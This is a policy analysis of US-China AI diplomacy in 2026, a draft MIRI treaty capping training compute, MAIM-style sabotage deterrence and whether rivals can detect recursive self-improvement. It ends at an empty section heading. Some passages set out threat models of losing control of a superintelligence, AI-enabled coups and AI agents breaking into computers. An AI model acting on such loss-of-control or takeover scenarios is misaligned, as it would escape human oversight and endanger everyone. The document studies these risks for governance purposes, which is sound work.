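### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have taken a few small steps towards reassurance. Their first official talks on AI, in 2024, went badly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie's analysts oppose giving China chips in exchange for safety commitments, and they consider a broad détente over AI neither realistic nor desirable.

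In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it.

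After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese text is nearly identical but refers to AI throughout and puts the next exchange "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". This is Trump's name for AI of any kind, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far better than humans. Neither quoted passage includes a promise to leave the other side's AI projects alone, which is the step Mazarr would take first.

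Neither passage defines an incident. An investment manager quoted by The Straits Times asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the channel. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, would expect an alert whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

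The channel would be most useful when one side needs to explain an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, in an article quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it was not attacking. A direct line would at least let Washington explain quickly. It would help much less with covert sabotage, since a government that had secretly disabled a data centre would use the channel to deny having done so.

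Some have compared the channel to the teleprinter hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, after urgent messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline's founding agreement did not define an emergency either, but it specified the circuits and equipment and obliged each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were only going to investigate. The AI channel could therefore work without an exact definition of an incident. But Johnson was reporting an action he had ordered, and a government may not know about an AI incident that begins inside a company. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

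Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI must not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Until Beijing confirms the agreement in writing, it rests on Bessent's account. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more operations, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's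 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The formal dialogue was a separate event, which UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported was set for 27 November. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. In early December, it was unclear from public reports whether it had taken place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

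Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt it even if neither side objected to the other's conduct on AI.

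## The case for limits set by treaty

Mazarr's plan would leave both powers building more capable AI every year, and under MAIM a power would stop a rival's project only when it judged the project too close to superintelligence. A third group thinks someone could still build superintelligence under either arrangement. They want governments to agree on a limit well short of superintelligence, check that everyone keeps to it, and hold it until researchers know how to control such a system. The group includes Barnett and Scher, who want governments to build the means for a halt first, and colleagues of theirs who have drafted the treaty.

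### Why the race would defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply to Americans who want a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs behind that proposal: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should not want to race.

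If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm Russia and China, both would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories while they still could. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways such an attack might be avoided and think that none would work. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. Washington might try secrecy, but, as Hendrycks says, a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody could slow down for safety. Security good enough to stop rivals from stealing the work would keep them from erasing the American lead this way, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

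The same beliefs also imply that the winner would be more likely to lose control of its system. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in ability. Such a jump would leave engineers little time to find out whether their methods of control still work. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army on Earth would also do more harm than losing control of a weaker one. Katzke and Futerman argue that people who believe in a decisive advantage should therefore consider loss of control both more likely and more harmful than other people do. They take no position on how likely it is.

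Even a superintelligence that stayed under human control could ruin the country that built it, because it would make a coup much easier. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. A race that Americans enter to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore end liberal democracy in the United States.

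This argument applies only to people who hold both beliefs. A government that expects gradual progress, as Mazarr does, has less to fear from competing. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A harder problem is that a government might accept every step of the argument and still race because it expects its rival to.

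### Restraint as a problem of trust

Game theorists distinguish two situations that can both end in a race. In a trust dilemma, each side likes joint restraint best but fears being the only one to refrain. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because a race is so dangerous that each side should prefer joint restraint even to winning.

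The table below gives one state's payoff for each outcome. The first column of numbers comes from the paper, and the other two are invented to show what changes when racing alone looks more attractive.

| | Katzke and Futerman | Racing alone is second best | Racing alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| The state races alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The state refrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
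| Chance of the rival refraining at which restraint pays | above 11% | above 50% | none |

In the middle column, let *p* be the chance that the rival refrains. Refraining is worth 4*p* on average, because it brings 4 if the rival also refrains and nothing otherwise. Racing brings 3 if the rival refrains and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Refraining is better when 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, which means *p* is above one half. A government that puts the chance at 40% will race, because the expected payoff is 1.8 for racing and 1.6 for refraining. At 60% it will refrain, because the expected payoff is 2.4 for refraining and 2.2 for racing. In this game, a treaty that raises each side's confidence from 40% to 60% is enough to make both refrain, without any punishment.

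With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a one-in-nine chance is enough, and they conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning holds for any similar values. The worse a race looks compared with joint restraint, the less trust a treaty needs.

In the last column, a government is sure that it can control superintelligence and finish before anyone attacks, so it values racing alone at 5. Racing is now worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always one more than refraining. Confidence in the rival no longer makes refraining the better choice, and complete confidence only makes cheating safer. A treaty would have to remove that extra unit through enforcement. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed two units.

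Ordinary penalties may be too small to deter cheating. Katzke and Futerman admit that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Enforcement would then have to stop the forbidden project, or at least expose it early. If the other side found out soon enough to restart its own project, the cheating state would get a payoff of 1 for a joint race instead of 5 for winning alone, so it would do better to choose restraint, with a payoff of 4.

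Which game the powers are in depends on what their leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND report whose title calls the race to AGI a prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he sees it similarly. Katzke and Futerman show how a government could knowingly gamble. Suppose Washington believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. A treaty that lowered its estimate of the Chinese risk to 5% would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman expect that once leaders understand the dangers, the prospect of war may be all the enforcement a treaty needs, though the people who have drafted such a treaty are less confident of this.

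### The terms of a draft agreement

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written a treaty in fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team proposes a halt that might last for decades. States could lift it when, for example, research on aligning AI with human aims had a years-long record of success.

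Any state could join, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The team estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor might need a couple of years if only those two countries paused. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The council could amend the treaty for everyone without a vote by the other members. France or India would therefore be accepting rules that the United States and China could rewrite, although the team expects powerful states to bargain for seats.

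The draft's approach to Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips, follows a precedent from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The main limit applies to the arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Members would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, a million billion billion operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Chinese inspector could block a medium-sized project in California and an American inspector could block one in Shenzhen. Smaller runs would not need approval. Owners could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The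 limit is lower than what some developers already use. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times that amount.

Members would also have 120 days to register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. This limit would complement the one on training, because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would still need a way to check what the chips were doing.

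The most unusual article would ban research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, a model that needs a hundred times the permitted amount today would fall within the limit in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the limit last. As a precedent they cite the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The ban is meant to address their worry, shared by Rendall and colleagues, that superintelligence will eventually run on ordinary hardware. It would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. The leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff to monitor, but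 a few people with commonly available computers could pursue a new approach that nobody was watching.

### Enforcement

Members would control exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, so states outside the treaty would not get the chips. Only members could own enough computing power to threaten the limit. If an outsider went ahead anyway, it would face sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

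As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take them on credible evidence of a forbidden project, whether it belonged to another member or an outsider. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the action to annex territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. The team's precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

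Many of these measures are also on MAIM's escalation ladder. The treaty's advantage is that its members would have agreed beforehand on what justifies an attack and promised not to retaliate if attacked on those grounds. A state outside the treaty would have made no such promise, so if Russia stayed out, a strike on a Russian data centre would be about as dangerous as it would be without one.

Enforcement would also be weak between the two founders. Under the draft, the council needs consensus to order a special inspection of a suspected site, and apparently to declare a violation as well, so the United States or China could block a case against itself. Its rival would then have to rely on its own spies and its right to take Protective Actions. This is close to the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, though with a clearer red line.

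A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. The team concedes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention switches that would let each power disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the treaty text.

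### A red line at chips and data centres

David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, had already explained in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) why he would put the limit so early. A red line deters only if nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, and if the other side can see the crossing. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which a state could react. Companies would also approach the line in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack, and a model built to write software would become better at AI research even if nobody intended it to.

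Abecassis also finds the argument for MAIM circular. Its proponents expect a state to gain the right to inspect its rival's projects by threatening sabotage. But the threat is credible only if the state can see the activity it threatens to respond to, and it would already need inspectors there to see it. Abecassis would set the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe much more easily. This addresses the visibility problem well, but it means acting against projects that may be years away from doing any harm.

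An early halt is also easier to maintain, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training. The draft still makes one large concession to convenience by leaving existing chips in service. This shortens the breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons a limit needs to reach the forbidden capability. If members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

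Limits on training may already come too late. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that such limits would not be enough once AI could substantially automate AI development. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this feedback loop were arguably visible, because AI coding agents had become so important to AI engineering. If they are right, negotiators starting now would probably need to restrict what existing models can do, which the MIRI team considers more invasive than limiting training.

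Abecassis acknowledges that an early line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. The draft adds that the United States would give up its lead, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. The draft argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave ten people or fewer in control of it.

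Whether such limits are worthwhile depends heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues rightly say that no other industry would be allowed to impose a 10% risk of human extinction. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. For someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand, decades without better medical AI would be a large sacrifice. A shorter halt would sacrifice less, and Scher and colleagues accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they would not count on it being enough.

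### What armed forces would give up

Armed forces have their own reasons to oppose a ban. Generals would want an AI that could find hidden submarines or break into any network for the same reason a rival would fear it. These abilities come largely from general-purpose models, so an early limit would stop many military uses along with the dangerous ones.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a treaty should cover superintelligence and leave most other AI alone. They agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because armies and businesses use nearly the same systems and inspectors would see too much. But a superintelligence project would be easier to tell apart from ordinary civilian work, and armies would be giving up a weapon that they have never had or depended on and that might act against them. States could make separate agreements about drones, automated cyberwarfare or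 AI that designs biological weapons.

That reply suits a narrow treaty better than MIRI's draft, whose limit is below the size of models that already exist. Armed forces could keep using today's models, but they would have to give up the next ordinary generation as well as superintelligence. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but either founder could veto an exemption for the other's armed forces. Armed forces have accepted this sort of sacrifice before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great naval powers scrapped dozens of warships they would have liked to keep, because their rivals were doing the same.

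### Governments and companies in 2026

Scher and colleagues admitted in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and the American government has shown little sign of it since. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown in AI. Rendall and colleagues list his administration among the critics who argue that regulation would let competitors get ahead, and they see China as less committed to a race. That makes China a more plausible partner, but it could still refuse to let American inspectors into its data centres.

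The MIRI team suggests reaching the treaty in stages. The first includes a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. In the second, the two countries would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a small part of the second stage.

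Company leaders are divided. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei is more willing to cooperate with China on regulation. Scher and colleagues think executives who fear superintelligence face the same problem as governments. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, indicated in 2025 that he had joined the race because it would go on without him.

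Support for a ban comes mostly from outside government. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the philosopher William MacAskill were among those who published further plans for international restrictions in 2026. Rendall and colleagues think steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible than capping its abilities. They also recommend joint safety research, which could still help if a treaty failed, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

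## Can a rival tell when an AI project has become dangerous?

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to decide which actions would trigger an attack, and then find out whether the rival has taken them. The other plans for the standoff also depend on good information. Mazarr wants each power to follow the other's progress closely enough to stay calm. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would have to rely on their own spies whenever one of them blocked a case against itself.

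### Intelligence recursion as the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, and they count only fully autonomous AI research, not today's AI-assisted research. In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis objected that this line comes very late and that companies can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. An earlier line, drawn at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, would be hard to apply because developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. Even after they finish a model, further training and better tools can extend its abilities in ways they did not foresee. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance, partly from what its spies hear about the developers' own guesses.

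Full automation is also a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the search. The model measures each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress feeds on itself, without any extra people or chips, when

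direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI's ability × effect of AI's ability on research) > 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery by 0.4% directly. It also makes AI 1% more capable, which speeds up discovery by another 0.5%. The total is 0.9%, so discovery speeds up by less than the algorithms improve, and their percentage growth slows. If AI becomes somewhat more useful to researchers and the 0.5% rises to 0.7%, the total is 1.1% and growth accelerates by itself. The company would still have the same buildings, chips and staff, and people might still do much of the work.

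A government that waited for a rival company to automate all its AI research could react too late, because progress might speed up substantially before then. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, criticises a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 for overlooking this possibility. The government could also attack a project that was not about to set off an intelligence explosion. Even after a company automated all its research, progress might be held back because the remaining ideas were harder to find or because experiments had to wait for chips.

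### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The clearest figures come from Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its AI model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figures use a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leading" is AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude had not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

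Recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, had therefore not begun at Anthropic. But the index rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months and, as in the slicing Abecassis describes, a rival would have struggled to say which day anything changed.

Anthropic calculated the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A state that decided to act when the index reached 50% would be relying on a number from the company it suspected.

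Outside researchers have not been able to measure the speed-up precisely either, even with the company's cooperation. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was unsure of that share too. It warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A foreign agency with a few stolen documents is unlikely to reach a much more precise estimate than METR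 did after eleven weeks with the company.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the feedback to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since AI coding agents arrived. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to make research 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% make it four times as productive. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and the gain per point has been rising, so the economists do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

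Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. A rival that wanted to enforce a red line at recursive self-improvement would therefore have to be given access to the company's internal records or steal them.

### Whether a vague line can deter

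Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven, so he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also thinks many of AI's advantages would take years to arrive, because scientists have to confirm discoveries and factories have to make things. He and his RAND colleagues feared that two governments waiting for a critical moment that neither could recognise would study each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

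Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the power grid. Courts also enforce laws that depend on imprecise words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that its aircraft were safe.

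People can recognise a blackout or a foreign jet overhead, and a court hears both sides after the event. But a government enforcing a line at recursion would have to act before the project finished, on evidence the other side would dispute. A vague line may well make the rival more cautious, but it doesn't help the government that made the threat decide when to carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague to be useful, so they want rivals to keep discussing how they would respond to specific developments. If recursion proves too close to superintelligence to be a safe trigger, they would use inspections to support earlier lines with wider margins. Their position would then be fairly close to that of Abecassis, who draws the line at chips and data centres.

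### What satellites can and cannot see

Outsiders can learn a lot about a project's location and how large it could become. Satellite photographs show a big data centre's construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors can pick up its heat. The power supply limits how many chips the site can run. Very roughly, an Nvidia H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them.

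A rival would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing. According to MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the proposed limit on training. At that rate, 70,000 would take about four hours. The rival could therefore conclude that the site was able to break the limit within hours, but not that it had done so. During training, thousands of chips tend to work and pause together, and a detailed record of the site's power use might reveal that pattern, though the owner could use batteries to smooth it out.

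A recursion would be harder still to recognise, because much of it would consist of finished models doing research, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That work would look like ordinary business from a satellite.

Two Cold War cases show how much this difference matters. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Politicians called the supposed American shortfall the "missile gap". American satellites began to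 return photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and by the following year Washington knew that it was ahead. The United States had 40 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had 4.

The satellites succeeded because the weapons were large objects that analysts could count. A mistaken estimate had helped start the American missile buildup, but correcting the estimate did little to slow it. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

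The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme far more successfully. It had joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons but kept developing them, partly in closed cities that most maps left out and ordinary citizens could not enter. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

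Satellites can detect an AI project's buildings, as they can detect missiles, but the work inside can be hidden, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Moscow ran that programme on a large scale for more than fifteen years before a defector exposed it, so satellite images are unlikely to settle whether a data centre has begun using AI to develop more capable AI.

### Why spies might miss it too

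Hackers and human sources can obtain information that satellites miss, but Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to doubt that they would learn enough.

States tend to watch chips, compute and data centres, which are easy to measure, but a project can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025, having developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies were using. He quotes the security publication The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and the Trump administrations professed surprise. DeepSeek had published the model on which it built R1, along with a technical report, the month before, but officials in Washington had apparently not grasped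 the significance.

His second reason is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and put it to use before agencies could collect evidence and governments could agree on what it meant. Delaney is less worried, because AI has so far improved fairly steadily and a sudden jump would be a surprise. He thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice. But he adds that influential people in China might dismiss even accurate reports, because they seem more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent.

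Arnold also points to the number of targets. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, several more are in allied countries in Europe, and some of them spread their work over many sites. He thinks China can watch its rival's projects more easily than the United States can, because American laboratories have had lax security, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches its own people much more freely. The models that Chinese companies release openly do help the Americans somewhat. If he is right, the United States would have to decide about sabotage on weaker evidence than China would have.

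Finally, spying can itself worsen the rivalry. During the Cold War, botched spying missions sometimes brought the superpowers close to dangerous escalation, although each had come to tolerate some spying by the other. Arnold doubts that governments would be so tolerant if they thought world domination was at stake. They would tighten secrecy and might spread false information that understated their progress. Khrushchev overstated Soviet progress, and either kind of lie would make a rival's intelligence reports less reliable.

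Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, but MAIM depends more on accurate intelligence than the other plans do. Overestimating a rival could lead a government committed to sabotage to attack a project that threatened nobody, while a government pursuing resilience would only waste money.

### How far to trust a warning

Even a good intelligence service will produce many false warnings if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a rival's project has a 5% chance of being dangerous at each review, and the service detects 90% of dangerous projects but raises a false alarm about 5% of harmless ones. In 1,000 reviews, it would on average find 45 of the 50 dangerous projects. It would also give 47.5 false warnings about the 950 harmless ones, so only about 49% of its warnings would be true.

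Catching more of the dangerous projects would hardly make warnings more reliable. An intelligence service that caught every one would still be right in only 51% of its warnings. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 83%. Learning what harmless projects look like would therefore help most, and their owners could help by agreeing to inspections.

A second warning from an independent source would raise the estimated chance of real danger from 49% to about 94%. But the two sources must not be prone to the same mistake. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. A satellite analyst and an informant at a chip importer could both be right about the chips but wrong about their purpose, so their agreement would add very little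 evidence of danger.

False alarms become more likely as the number of targets grows. If a Chinese agency with the same error rate reviewed twelve harmless American laboratories, it would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If it repeated the review every few months, it would soon raise one. Whether Beijing would then attack depends on what it feared would happen if it waited, but MAIM calls for states to be ready to do so.

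The lack of a warning would be more informative. With these numbers, a project that set off no alarm would have only about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. That figure assumes the owner makes no special effort to hide the project, but the owner of a dangerous project probably would.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found, in a simple model of a race to build AI, that rivals are not always safer when they know more about each other. Each team has a level of ability, which the model draws at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity,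 which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the paper's formulas for two sets of conditions.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, ability between 0 and 2 | Enmity 0.5, ability between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 56% |
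| Everyone's ability | 42% | 42% |

The danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's ability, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk. If abilities differed less, the first row would be above zero but still the lowest. When teams know only their own ability, weak teams cut corners, and the danger is greatest when both are weak. When they also know each other's ability, they cut corners whenever their abilities are close, even if both are strong. Which of these last two cases is more dangerous depends on how hostile the teams are and how widely their abilities differ.

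In that model the best team always wins, which is implausible for research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In one example they plot, full knowledge of the rival's ability becomes more dangerous than knowing only one's own once decisiveness reaches about 6. At that level, a state evenly matched with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of its safety. At a decisiveness of 1, the same reduction raises it only to about 52.5%, and few governments would accept a greater risk of disaster for that. In less decisive races, openness makes everyone safer, because states that discover they are far apart in ability compete less.

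The political scientists use Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, to illustrate the danger of a close and public race. President Eisenhower had been in no hurry to launch an American satellite, but after Sputnik he gave the project priority, and the United States put one into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and its rivals did not race to match it because they did not know about the program. Secrecy kept the region calmer, although it might have made the world less stable if more governments had come to rely on it.

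The effect of good intelligence on a rival's AI project depends on how fast AI progresses. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, a small lead matters little, and he has good reason to want each side well informed about the other. If an intelligence recursion can turn a lead of weeks into dominance, the race becomes highly decisive just as the recursion begins. Intelligence agencies that correctly told both governments they were level would then give each a reason to skip safety tests.

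These models describe accidents and leave out attacks and negotiations between rivals. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to what they learn. In the second model, a state that knows it is far behind often gives up. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development over safe development more often. If leaders behave like those participants, learning of a rival's lead could make the trailing side reckless.

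### When spying turns into theft

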